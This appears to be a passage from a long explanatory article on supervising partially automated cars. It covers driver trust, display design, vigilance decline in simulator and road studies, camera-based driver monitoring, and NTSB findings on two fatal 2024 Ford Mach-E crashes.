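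To illustrate the possible benefit with invented figures, suppose the automation misses one stopped car in ten and the driver misses one in a hundred. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same car only one time in a thousand. But their misses are related, since darkness hampers both cameras and eyes, and a car ahead can hide the same obstacle from both until it swerves. If the automation also misses half of the cars that the driver misses, both miss one car in two hundred, which is five times as many. Drivers who have come to rely on the automation also watch less closely, which would raise the figure further.

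Even a driver who has seen the stopped car may not act if they believe the automation has detected it too. They may wait to see whether their own car starts to brake, travelling 31 metres for every second they wait. Banks and Stanton cite a 1999 experiment by de Waard and colleagues on an automated highway, in which half the drivers failed to take back control after a malfunction because they believed the system would intervene.

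### What each must know about the other

A driver's mental model is their idea of what the automation can do and how it will behave. Experience can make this model less accurate. Ford's cruise control can follow a moving car to a stop in a queue. It may also brake for a vehicle that was already stopped, if the Ford is traveling below 65 mph. After months of this, a driver could reasonably conclude that the car stops for stopped traffic, and the owner's manual would not correct them. It warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but the NTSB found that it does not mention the 65 mph limit.

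The driver also has to know which functions are on at any moment. Aviation has a long history of mode confusion, in which the crew believe that the automation is in one state while it is in another. In *Driving automation*, Young, Stanton and Harris list a crash near Strasbourg in 1992 in which confusion over the descent mode led an Airbus A320 to fly into the ground, killing 87 people. They also describe mode changes that pilots do not notice. For example, a pilot who increases the rate of climb may unknowingly cancel an earlier instruction to level off, and find out only when the aircraft passes the intended height. They saw the same danger in an early Honda system that switched by itself between plain cruise control, distance keeping, and distance keeping with steering, so that a driver could be relying on a protection that was no longer active.

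Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, point out that calibrated trust can be low, as when a driver rightly expects little of a poor system. Trust should also vary with the situation. A driver might rely on the automation to follow a moving lorry but not to stop for a broken-down one. Questionnaires are an unreliable measure of trust. In research by Miller and colleagues that Carsten and Martens describe, many people who had said the automation could handle a situation intervened when they met it in a simulator, and some who had said it could not did nothing.

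The automation needs information about the driver too, such as whether they are looking ahead and how soon they could take over. Partners have a common frame of reference, or common ground, when they share enough information about the situation and each other to coordinate. Klein and colleagues listed four requirements for joint work between people and machines: common ground, an agreement to work together, the ability to predict each other, and the ability to direct each other. In the cut-out, common ground has broken down if the driver sees a stopped car while the software registers an empty lane, and neither has any sign of the difference.

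### Carsten and Martens's display principles

The driver and the automation maintain much of their common ground through the car's displays and controls. Carsten and Martens propose six principles for these displays and controls, and count sounds, the feel of the pedals and steering, and the car's movements as part of the display.

| Principle | What it means for a Level 2 car |
|---|---|
| Make capabilities and status clear | Show at a glance whether the automation is controlling speed, steering or both. Signal every switch-off with a sound as well as a symbol. |
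| Encourage calibrated trust | Help the driver predict whether the system can cope, early enough for them to act. |
| Keep attention at the right level | Require hands on the wheel almost continuously, with intrusive warnings and consequences for drivers who let go. |
| Minimise surprises | Allow a function to be switched on only where it works well. Make poor performance obvious, for example by slowing down. |
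| Provide comfort | Drive smoothly and predictably. Show little information, preferably near the driver's line of sight. |
| Be usable | Use standard symbols and few modes. Prevent accidental activation. |

The cars that Carsten and Martens reviewed in 2017 and 2018 often fell short of the first principle. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the automated steering stopped working properly. A driver who was correctly watching the road could easily miss this change. Some systems also made no sound when they stopped working, so the driver would find out when the car began to drift.

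The principles can also conflict with one another. Carsten and Martens expect that as a system becomes more reliable, drivers will be more comfortable and trust it more, but will also respond more slowly, and that surprises will be rarer but have worse effects. Their third principle conflicts with current hands-free Level 2 systems, because they argue that drivers who take their hands off the wheel tend to take their attention off the road too. If they are right, hands-free Level 2 driving is a design mistake, however good the display.

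### Silent failures

Several of these principles depend on the car giving a warning, which it can do only if the software has detected a problem. In a silent failure, the automation makes an error without warning the driver. The software may have missed an object, or planned a path that runs into one. Wang and colleagues think silent failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars than requests to take over, although most experiments have studied the requests.

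A display can still help with a silent failure by showing what the software has detected, or where it intends to go, and leaving the driver to spot the error. Wang and colleagues tested this idea in a study published in April 2026. They recruited 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 who knew driver-assistance systems, and put them in a moving simulator on city streets. Images projected onto the view ahead took one of four forms:

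- no added information
- coloured boxes round the vehicles, pedestrians and signs that the system had detected
- a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping margin
- the boxes and the planned path together

Each participant used one form, either by day or by night, with six people in each combination. Each participant encountered six silent failures, in which no alarm sounded. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the others, it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. For participants with a display, the box that should have surrounded the hazard was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both. The researchers recorded whether and when participants braked or steered, measured their brain and muscle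 activity, and after each event asked about awareness, trust and perceived safety.

Participants took over in time in about 85% of the 218 events analysed, out of a possible 288. The type of display had no significant direct effect on that rate (p = 0.2), but it did affect participants' reported awareness and trust. Those with boxes alone rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than those with no display, on a scale up to 7 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.04). Showing the planned path raised trust by 15.5 points, and the combined display raised it by 20.8, where individual scores ranged from 0 to 91. Boxes alone had no significant effect on trust.

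Wang and colleagues argue that the displays improved takeovers by raising awareness. In their statistical model, the boxes raised awareness by 0.84 units, and each unit of awareness raised the score for takeover success by 0.51, so the indirect effect was 0.43 (the product of the two). The indirect effect was 0.33 for the planned path and 0.21 for the combined display. All three effects were statistically significant.

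This is weaker evidence than a direct improvement would have been. Participants rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had turned out. Greater awareness may have helped them avoid a pedestrian, but avoiding one may well have led them to rate their awareness higher. With groups this small, the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. The surroundings mattered far more than the display. Participants took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view, and about 0.6 seconds later at night. Wang and colleagues write of heightened awareness at night, but by their own estimates it was 0.25 points lower than during the day.

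The experiment also differed from the motorway cut-out in two ways that favoured the displays. The hazards, or clues to them, were visible for 8 to 15 seconds, compared with two or three seconds in the cut-out. Participants had practised with a silent failure and then met six more in one session, so they had good reason to expect another. Drivers on a real motorway may go months without a silent failure, and the studies of rare hazards suggest they would be much slower to notice a missing box.

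### Whether more information helps

A common objection to such displays is that they give the driver one more thing to look at. Carsten and Martens raised it about a Tesla display that showed the surrounding vehicles on a screen. The picture keeps the driver's eyes inside the car, and the driver has to notice what is missing from the picture to find an error in it. They thought the display was better suited to building trust than to keeping a Level 2 driver ready, and more appropriate for Levels 3 and 4.

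The 2026 results partly support them. The combined display gave participants the most information and raised trust the most, but their awareness was 0.45 points lower than with boxes alone and about the same as with no display. This is what we would expect if extra information produced false confidence. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' study also trusted the car most with the fullest display. Boxes alone, however, raised awareness without significantly raising trust, and they appeared over the road, so participants did not have to look away to see them. The objection is therefore stronger against crowded displays and dashboard screens than against a few marks in the driver's line of sight.

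Young and colleagues prefer automation that communicates as a human co-driver does. They endorse a proposal to use the cruise control's radar to show drivers how soon they would reach the vehicle ahead, which people judge poorly, rather than to control speed. This would not help with a stopped car that the software had failed to pick out, because there would be no figure to show. But the software does register when the car it was following has left the lane, and a short tone at that moment could prompt the driver to look back at the road. The tone would also sound whenever the car ahead changed lanes for an ordinary reason, so drivers might soon learn to ignore it.

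## Why the driver must keep watch, and why attention fades

Displays and tones can only help a driver who is paying attention. On a long motorway trip, the automation may need no correction for hours, and then the driver may have a second or two to brake. There are good reasons to ask the driver to watch the road the whole time, but psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen.

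### The argument for supervision

Three facts about current Level 2 systems make supervision necessary:

1. The automation meets situations that it cannot handle.
2. It does not always detect that it is in one.
3. Some of these situations leave only seconds to act.

When all three are true of the same event, only a driver who was already watching can prevent a crash, because one who first has to put down a phone and work out what is happening will be too late. The stationary car on a dark motorway, described earlier, is such an event.

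Better technology could make any of the three false. The automation would not face situations beyond its abilities if its makers limited it to roads and weather it could handle, and gave it a way to stop safely when those conditions ended. Level 4 systems have to work this way.

Detecting every failure is harder, because the software has to detect its own misses, which it failed to do in the Philadelphia crash. An independent sensor can help, since a disagreement between two sensors suggests that something is wrong. A Level 3 system has to detect every failure wherever it operates.

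Drivers would have more time if the car travelled more slowly or detected trouble from much further away. To give the ten seconds' warning that Mercedes's Drive Pilot offered, a car travelling at 95 km/h has to detect a stationary obstacle 264 metres ahead. At 130 km/h, the distance rises to 361 metres.

Even if all three facts hold, they show only that someone or something has to watch. A second automated system could do part of the job, as automatic emergency braking already does. The driver gets the rest because they are in the car and can see the road, but that doesn't guarantee they will do it well.

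### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. The operator therefore still has to do some of the hardest parts of the job, but without the easy parts that kept them in practice.

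Bainbridge pointed out that manual skills decline when people do not use them. An operator usually takes over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual when they have had less practice. Designers also ask the operator to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, even though they installed it because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge cited vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

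A more reliable machine makes these problems worse. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, cite an on-road analysis of one advanced system that needed its driver to intervene only every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 mph. A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year with such a system would intervene 40 to 67 times. If the system were ten times as reliable, the same driver would intervene only four to seven times a year, and would get little practice at taking over and see few examples of what the automation can't do.

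More reliable automation can still make a car safer overall, but a less attentive driver can cancel the benefit. Suppose the automation fails every 200 miles and the driver misses one failure in twenty, or one every 4,000 miles. Making failures ten times rarer raises that distance to 40,000 miles if the driver stays as alert as before, but leaves it at 4,000 if the driver now misses half of them. These figures are invented, but the laboratory study of rare hazards described earlier suggests that a large rise in misses is plausible.

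### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out, and published the results in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948). Each participant sat alone in front of an unmarked white dial. A black pointer jumped once a second, taking 100 jumps to complete the circle. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to press a key. Each half-hour included about 1,800 movements, of which 12 were double jumps at irregular intervals.

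During the two-hour test, participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found a similar pattern. According to McWilliams and Ward, most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes.

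Mackworth's participants still caught more than 70% of the signals at the end, so their attention had only partly faded. In other tests, he found that telling people whether they had caught or missed each signal largely prevented the decline. Drivers rarely get such feedback. A driver who fails to notice a car braking ahead may never find out, because the automation brakes anyway.

### Why vigilance declines

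Researchers disagree about the cause, and the disagreement matters because the explanations call for different remedies.

According to the underload account, drivers become less alert and stop engaging with the task because they have so little to do, so giving them more to do should help. McWilliams and Ward favour this account for partially automated driving. In the studies they reviewed, people often reported a lower workload after automated drives than after manual ones, and their engagement with the task fell during the drive. Mishler and Chen suggest in *Boring and Demanding* that a second task related to driving may reduce the decline in vigilance.

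The depleted-resources account, also called overload, holds instead that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can restore it. The remedy is therefore rest or an easier task. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, object that nobody has clearly defined this resource. It is unlikely to be energy, because the brain's total energy use hardly changes between rest and a demanding task. They suggest that a long watch may instead overload the connections between brain cells, which sleep later restores.

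A driver's attention may also drift to their own thoughts. Körber and colleagues, in *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, had people monitor a simulated motorway drive. Chong and Baldwin report that the participants' pupils shrank as the drive went on, a sign of lower arousal, that their reactions to tones tended to slow, and that they reported more mind-wandering at the end. In Chong and Baldwin's account of mind-wandering, as watching becomes more tiring and less rewarding, the brain systems that control arousal make it easier for other thoughts to compete for attention. They cite an experiment by Bier and colleagues in which drivers who played a game that rewarded good manual driving took longer to feel tired and had fewer accidents.

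The last explanation is that people learn not to expect hazards. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons for missing a hazard. One is the observer's sensitivity, which is their ability to tell a hazard from a harmless object, and the other is their bias, which is how much evidence they want before responding. If *p* is the proportion of objects that are hazards, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best policy is to respond only when a hazard is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely as a harmless object to produce the evidence. This threshold is 9 when one object in ten is a hazard and 99 when one in a hundred is. An observer who has learned that hazards are rare will therefore miss more of them, even when they are not tired or bored. On the road a miss is far worse than a false alarm, so a driver should respond to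 much weaker evidence than this formula implies, but after months of uneventful driving they may learn to wait for stronger evidence.

These causes can act together. An underloaded driver may daydream, and one who expects nothing to happen has less reason to stop daydreaming. Researchers can partly separate the causes by measuring false alarms as well as misses. If misses rise while false alarms fall, the observer may simply have become more cautious about reporting a signal, whereas a fall in sensitivity means that they have become worse at telling when a signal is present.

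### Greenlee and colleagues' hazard experiments

The clearest evidence of a vigilance decrement in automated driving comes from three simulator experiments by one group. In the first, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), people monitored a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards that the automation would miss. They reacted more slowly at the end than at the beginning and detected 30% fewer hazards, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also found the task demanding and stressful.

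*Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (Rice University, 2019) describes the group's second experiment, which tested whether the amount of work made a difference. Sixty students, with an average age of about 20, each monitored a car that drove itself down a straight, foggy road at 60 mph for 40 minutes. Other cars waited at junctions, and about one in twenty stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. Participants had to press a button when they saw one that stuck out. Each car was visible for a third of a second. A car appeared every two seconds for half of the participants and every four seconds for the rest. The cars either alternated between left and right or appeared on a random side.

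Participants detected fewer of the hazards as the drive went on, with most of the decline between the first ten minutes and the second. Detection fell by 6% in the easiest condition and 20% in the hardest. Time accounted for 15% of the variation left after removing the other effects (partial eta squared 0.15). False alarms fell too, so participants had become more cautious about reporting hazards. This may have been partly because one car in ten was dangerous during practice, which could have led them to expect more hazards than they then met. But practice does not explain why their sensitivity, the ability to tell dangerous cars from safe ones, also fell (partial eta squared 0.06).

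The researchers concluded that drivers were overloaded, since participants did worse when cars came faster or from unpredictable sides. This is good evidence against underload in this task, because underload predicts that busier participants would do better. It is weaker evidence for depleted resources, because any account of attention would predict that people miss more when they have twice as much to inspect. The depletion account also predicts that detection will decline faster in the harder conditions, but the decline was not significantly faster.

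The task was also much busier than supervising a real car. Even in the slower condition, participants met a hazard every 75 seconds on average, more than a hundred times as often as the driver in McWilliams and Ward's example has to intervene. This may be why Greenlee's participants reported a high workload while people in other automated-driving studies reported a low one. Attention could fade because of overload in dense traffic and because of underload on an empty motorway.

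Neither experiment included manual driving, so neither could show that automation caused the decline. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024) reports a third experiment, which did include it. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell over 40 minutes in both manual and automated driving. Only participants in the automated car became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and gave more false alarms. Automation therefore seems to add to a decline that long, dull drives cause anyway.

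### Attention in the first few minutes

Attention may fall before drivers have had time to tire much. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017), in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, recorded the brain activity of 20 young adults during six simulated drives of about five minutes each. Three drives were manual and three were automated, at different speeds. A tone sounded every second, and participants pressed a button whenever they heard the higher of two pitches, which was one tone in five.

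Electrodes on the scalp pick up a wave called the P3 about a third of a second after such a tone. A larger P3 usually means that the brain gave more attention to working out what the sound was. The P3 was smaller when the car drove itself (partial eta squared 0.245, p < 0.05), even though automated driving was less demanding and might have been expected to leave participants more attention for the tones. An earlier wave associated with simply perceiving the sound did not change.

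The participants still responded correctly to over 98% of the tones in every condition, and at about the same speed. Solís-Marcos and colleagues suggest that attention may shrink when a task is easy, or that people may make less effort. Either could slow down a driver who suddenly has to act, but the experiment contained no emergencies. It shows that the brain's response to tones changed within minutes, but not that drivers miss hazards that early.

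In *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), 27 volunteers drove a simulator for ten minutes by hand and ten with automation, passing ten billboards each time. They spent 65% of the time looking at the road and mirrors when driving manually, and 42% with automation. In a surprise test afterwards, they recognised an average of 4.4 billboards from the manual drive and 6.0 from the automated one.

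The participants were therefore still paying attention to the scenery outside, which is more consistent with spare capacity than with exhaustion. This is also worrying, because a driver reading a billboard has to notice a hazard and then switch attention to it.

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*. They tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator who had no other task to do. The share of time participants spent looking through the windscreen did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving (p = 0.506). When the automation was on, they looked at a tablet about 1.6 times as long as in manual driving, and at the speedometer a third as long. The tablet showed road works ahead and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so looking at it was partly supervision.

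These participants may have kept looking outside because their route took them through roadworks, traffic jams and repeated handovers, while Jalal Eddine's volunteers had a straight, nearly featureless motorway. Cai and colleagues expected people who trusted the car more to monitor it less. But they asked for a trust rating only after the drive, so they can't tell whether trust led people to look away or grew because they looked away and nothing went wrong.

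Longer drives add fatigue to these early changes. Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people complete two one-hour simulated drives, one manual and one automated. Brain rhythms associated with fatigue were stronger in the automated drive, and participants' eyes were closed more of the time. Both measures rose over the hour in both modes. Another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, found that most drivers responded to hazards early in manual mode but tended to wait and react when the automation was on.

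### Four weeks with a partially automated car

Simulator participants know that researchers are testing their attention. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) measured how often people pick up a phone or food in ordinary driving. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT, lent Volvo S90s to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to hold the wheel. Cameras recorded the drivers, and the analysis covered 138.8 hours on motorway-type roads.

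Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows how much of the time drivers were using their eyes and hands for something other than driving, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating or grooming.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
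|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B seem to have been wary of Pilot Assist at first and then relaxed. Drivers in group C were busy with something else about a third of the time from the start. Drivers in groups A and C also took both hands off the wheel more often with the system on, though never more than about 6% of the time. In group A's last two weeks, the odds of driving with no hands on the wheel were 17 times as high as in manual driving (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 88).

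The trial is good evidence that some drivers do other things more often when the car steers, but weaker evidence of how this behaviour changes over time. The figures for groups A and B in the second fortnight come from only 1.6 hours of Pilot Assist use between 20 people, and group B's 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes. The overall increase over manual driving was statistically significant for group B in the second fortnight (odds ratio 3.32, interval 2.03 to 5.45) and for group C in the first (2.25, interval 1.10 to 4.58), but not for group A in either.

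The groups differed in more than their software. Before the trial, the researchers stressed the system's limits to groups A and B and its benefits to group C, and they recruited group C by different rules. The second update made the car's reminders to hold the wheel more insistent, yet group C was the most distracted. Training, habit or the amount of motorway driving may have mattered more than the update.

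The trial also did not measure whether drivers missed hazards. Reagan and colleagues leave open whether eating or using a screen is safer with lane centring than without it, since the automation's help might outweigh the extra distraction.

### Evidence that attention holds up

Some studies have found little or no loss of attention. In a study by Szalma and colleagues (2014), participants moved through a realistic three-dimensional scene and detected targets equally well throughout. The researchers suspected that artificial displays caused much of the decline seen in laboratory tests. Greenlee's later experiments contradicted their findings.

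Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. A hazard straight ahead seems to draw the driver's attention even if they have lost track of the traffic. This is reassuring only for drivers who look up in time, not for those still looking down when the car in front swerves.

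Research on real roads complicates the underload account. Reagan and colleagues describe two studies by McDonnell and colleagues, who used brain activity to estimate drivers' workload on American interstates. People new to partial automation had about the same workload with it as without it. After six weeks of using the cars as their own, they had a higher workload with the automation on than in manual driving. Their workload had fallen since their first automated drive only on the simpler of the interstates. These drivers may have learned to relax on easy roads while still working to supervise the car on harder ones. That would be sensible, although drivers least expect a stopped car on an easy road.

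Simulator and road studies mostly measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In a simulator, researchers can stage dozens of hazards and count the misses. Greenlee and colleagues took away participants' phones and watches and told them exactly what to look for, so their results concern people who are trying to watch. On the road, real danger may keep drivers more alert, but phones and errands can distract them. Researchers can't safely stage a stopped car in front of these drivers, so they have to rely on gaze, brain activity or what drivers do with their hands. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found little overlap between the tasks in those experiments and the tasks used to establish the classic vigilance decrement. They also found major differences in instructions and conditions between simulators and real roads.

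A few road studies measure detection over time. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people respond to a simple signal while driving a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. According to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems*, vigilance declined more with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, with significant differences between the cars. The decline therefore also occurs outside the simulator, and its size seems to depend partly on the system's design.

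## How cars check that the driver is watching

Carmakers cannot rely on drivers to keep watching unprompted, so they fit driver monitoring systems. Sensors track the driver's hands, head or eyes, and software uses a rule to classify the driver as attentive or inattentive. The car alerts an inattentive driver. If the driver ignores the alerts, the car may slow down, stop, or prevent the driver from switching the automation back on.

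Both fatal Ford crashes in early 2024 happened while such a system was running. In San Antonio the rule was too lenient, and in Philadelphia the software probably misclassified looking at a phone as looking at the road.

### Sensing hands and eyes

The older method uses a torque sensor, which measures turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a while (15 seconds in Ford's hands-required mode), the car reminds the driver to hold the wheel. Some other cars have a touch-sensitive rim, so the driver only has to hold the wheel, not turn it.

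Neither sensor detects where the driver is looking, and a weight hung on the wheel can fool a torque sensor. The NTSB's investigation of a 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, but the sensor had detected the driver's hands for a total of only 25 seconds. In 2020, after investigating another Tesla crash, in which the driver had been playing a game on his phone, the NTSB repeated its recommendation that six carmakers find a better way to check drivers' attention.

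The better method is usually a camera pointed at the driver's face. Ford mounts its camera on top of the steering column. The software estimates head position and gaze direction, then assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, instruments, central screen or footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen. The gaze estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, which is about 6.6 centimetres at the lower edge of the windscreen.

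Ford did not design this camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate feature monitors the driver's steering for drowsiness, so it doesn't work during automated driving, when Scanlon and colleagues found stronger signs of fatigue.

### Ford's five-second rule

Any rule has to tell a harmless glance at the speedometer from real distraction. Ford's software treats the driver as distracted after five seconds of looking away from the road without a break. The alerts then build up:

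1. A warning appears among the instruments, with a chime unless the driver is already looking there.
2. A driver who keeps looking at the instruments gets the chime three seconds later.
3. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds an alert that the driver can feel.
4. Finally, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

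The timer's weakness is that a single 0.2-second look at the road resets it to zero. A driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for an hour without an alert, while looking away 96% of the time.

### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 in hands-free mode at almost 75 mph, 5 mph above the limit. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Some of its rear lights were probably on. A driver further ahead had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, by her estimate at least five seconds before the crash, so the NTSB does not class this as a cut-out. The Ford hit the Honda without braking, and the Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol level was nearly four times the Texas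 standard for presuming impairment, which may be why he had stopped.

The Ford's driver was 44, had owned the car since it was new and had driven it almost 12,000 miles. Police found no sign that he was drunk. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", but all he could tell police about the Honda was that he "saw a black thing".

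The monitoring system recorded the driver's gaze for the last five seconds, and the table applies three rules to those glances. One rule is Ford's, and another comes from Euro NCAP, whose tests require an alert when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The third is an invented buffer that starts at two seconds, loses a second for every second the driver looks away, refills at the same rate when they look back, and triggers an alert when it is empty.

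| Where he looked | For how long | Ford's timer (alert at 5 s) | Total time off the road (Euro NCAP alert at 10 s) | Two-second buffer (alert at 0 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 1.4 s | 1.0 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s | 0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 s | 3.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s | 0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 s | 4.0 s | 0.2 s |

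He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but Ford's timer never got past 1.6. The software recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and issued no alert. (These durations come from the NTSB's analysis. An earlier passage in its report puts his total time looking ahead at no more than 0.4 seconds.)

The buffer would have run out 2.2 seconds before impact, with the Honda 73 metres away. Even then, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have hit the Honda at about 61 mph, though he might have steered round it. An alarm based on a buffer this small would also sound during a lot of ordinary driving, and drivers tend to ignore or defeat alarms that annoy them.

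These five seconds alone would not have triggered Euro NCAP's rule, so the result depends on what he did earlier. Ford's system had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. The NTSB adds up all these glances and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That seems too high, because most of the glance before the earlier alert fell outside that period. Counting only the time that must have fallen within it gives at least 10 to 13 seconds.

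That still reaches Euro NCAP's limit, so its rule would have triggered by the time of the later Ford alert, unless he had looked at the road for two full seconds at some point between the long glances, which the data do not show. Euro NCAP also limits a single look away to three seconds, which would have brought the later alert forward by at least two seconds, to about 10 seconds before impact.

Eight seconds was enough time to avoid the Honda. The driver must have looked up when the alert sounded, because the alert had stopped by the time the five-second recording began. The Honda was then roughly 270 metres away, and its image was growing by only about 0.05 degrees per second, too slowly for a quick look to show that it was stationary. The alert got his eyes back on the road, but not for long enough for him to work out what was ahead.

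The NTSB gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation display. It attributes the distraction to overreliance on the automation. It lists the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph on Interstate 95, in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the Elantra's driver had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed the Elantra's driver, who was getting out, and the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra.

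The Ford's driver was 23. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08 for presuming impairment. She had also used cannabis, though the tests could not show how recently. Her speed also reduced the time she had to react. The road curved, and the Elantra would have come into view about 160 metres away if no other vehicle was blocking it. She would have covered that distance in five seconds at her speed, compared with nearly eight at the limit.

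The monitoring system alerted the driver 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded with high confidence that she was attentive and looking at the road. But a photograph its camera took two seconds before impact shows her left hand near the top of the steering wheel, with the thumb wrapped round a dark, straight-edged object. The NTSB thinks the object was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they do not cover other apps, and investigators never obtained the phone.

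In November 2024 the investigators tested whether the system could have missed a driver looking at a phone. They sat a man in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the photograph, and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The software classed his gaze as "Front Windshield" whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked there without the phone, it correctly classed his gaze as on the instruments.

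The camera pointed at his face from below, so most of the phone was outside the picture. The direction of his eyes did not reveal that he was looking at the phone either, because it was in his line of sight to the road. The test involved only one person, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. The test shows that she could have used a phone without setting off an alert, but it does not prove that she did.

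A stricter timer would have made no difference here, because the software was counting her glances at the phone as glances at the road. It would have had to detect the phone itself or what her hands were doing to recognize that she was distracted. Euro NCAP's tests include a phone held at the upper left or upper right of the wheel.

The NTSB attributes the crash to the driver's failure to respond because of impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone. It attributes the distraction to her misuse of and overreliance on the automation. It lists her speed and Ford's failure to tie the automation properly to its optional speed-limiting function as contributing factors.

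### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers learn what a monitoring system responds to. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked their attention only through the torque sensor. A driver could pass this check by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial.

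Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half of these came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds. In 72 cases they were too slow and the warnings escalated. In 16 of those, Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip, and 12 of the 16 lockouts involved the same person.

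Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers seem to have learned how long they could wait, since both rates should have fallen if the reminders had made them more attentive. Around each reminder, they increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel sooner after the reminder stopped.

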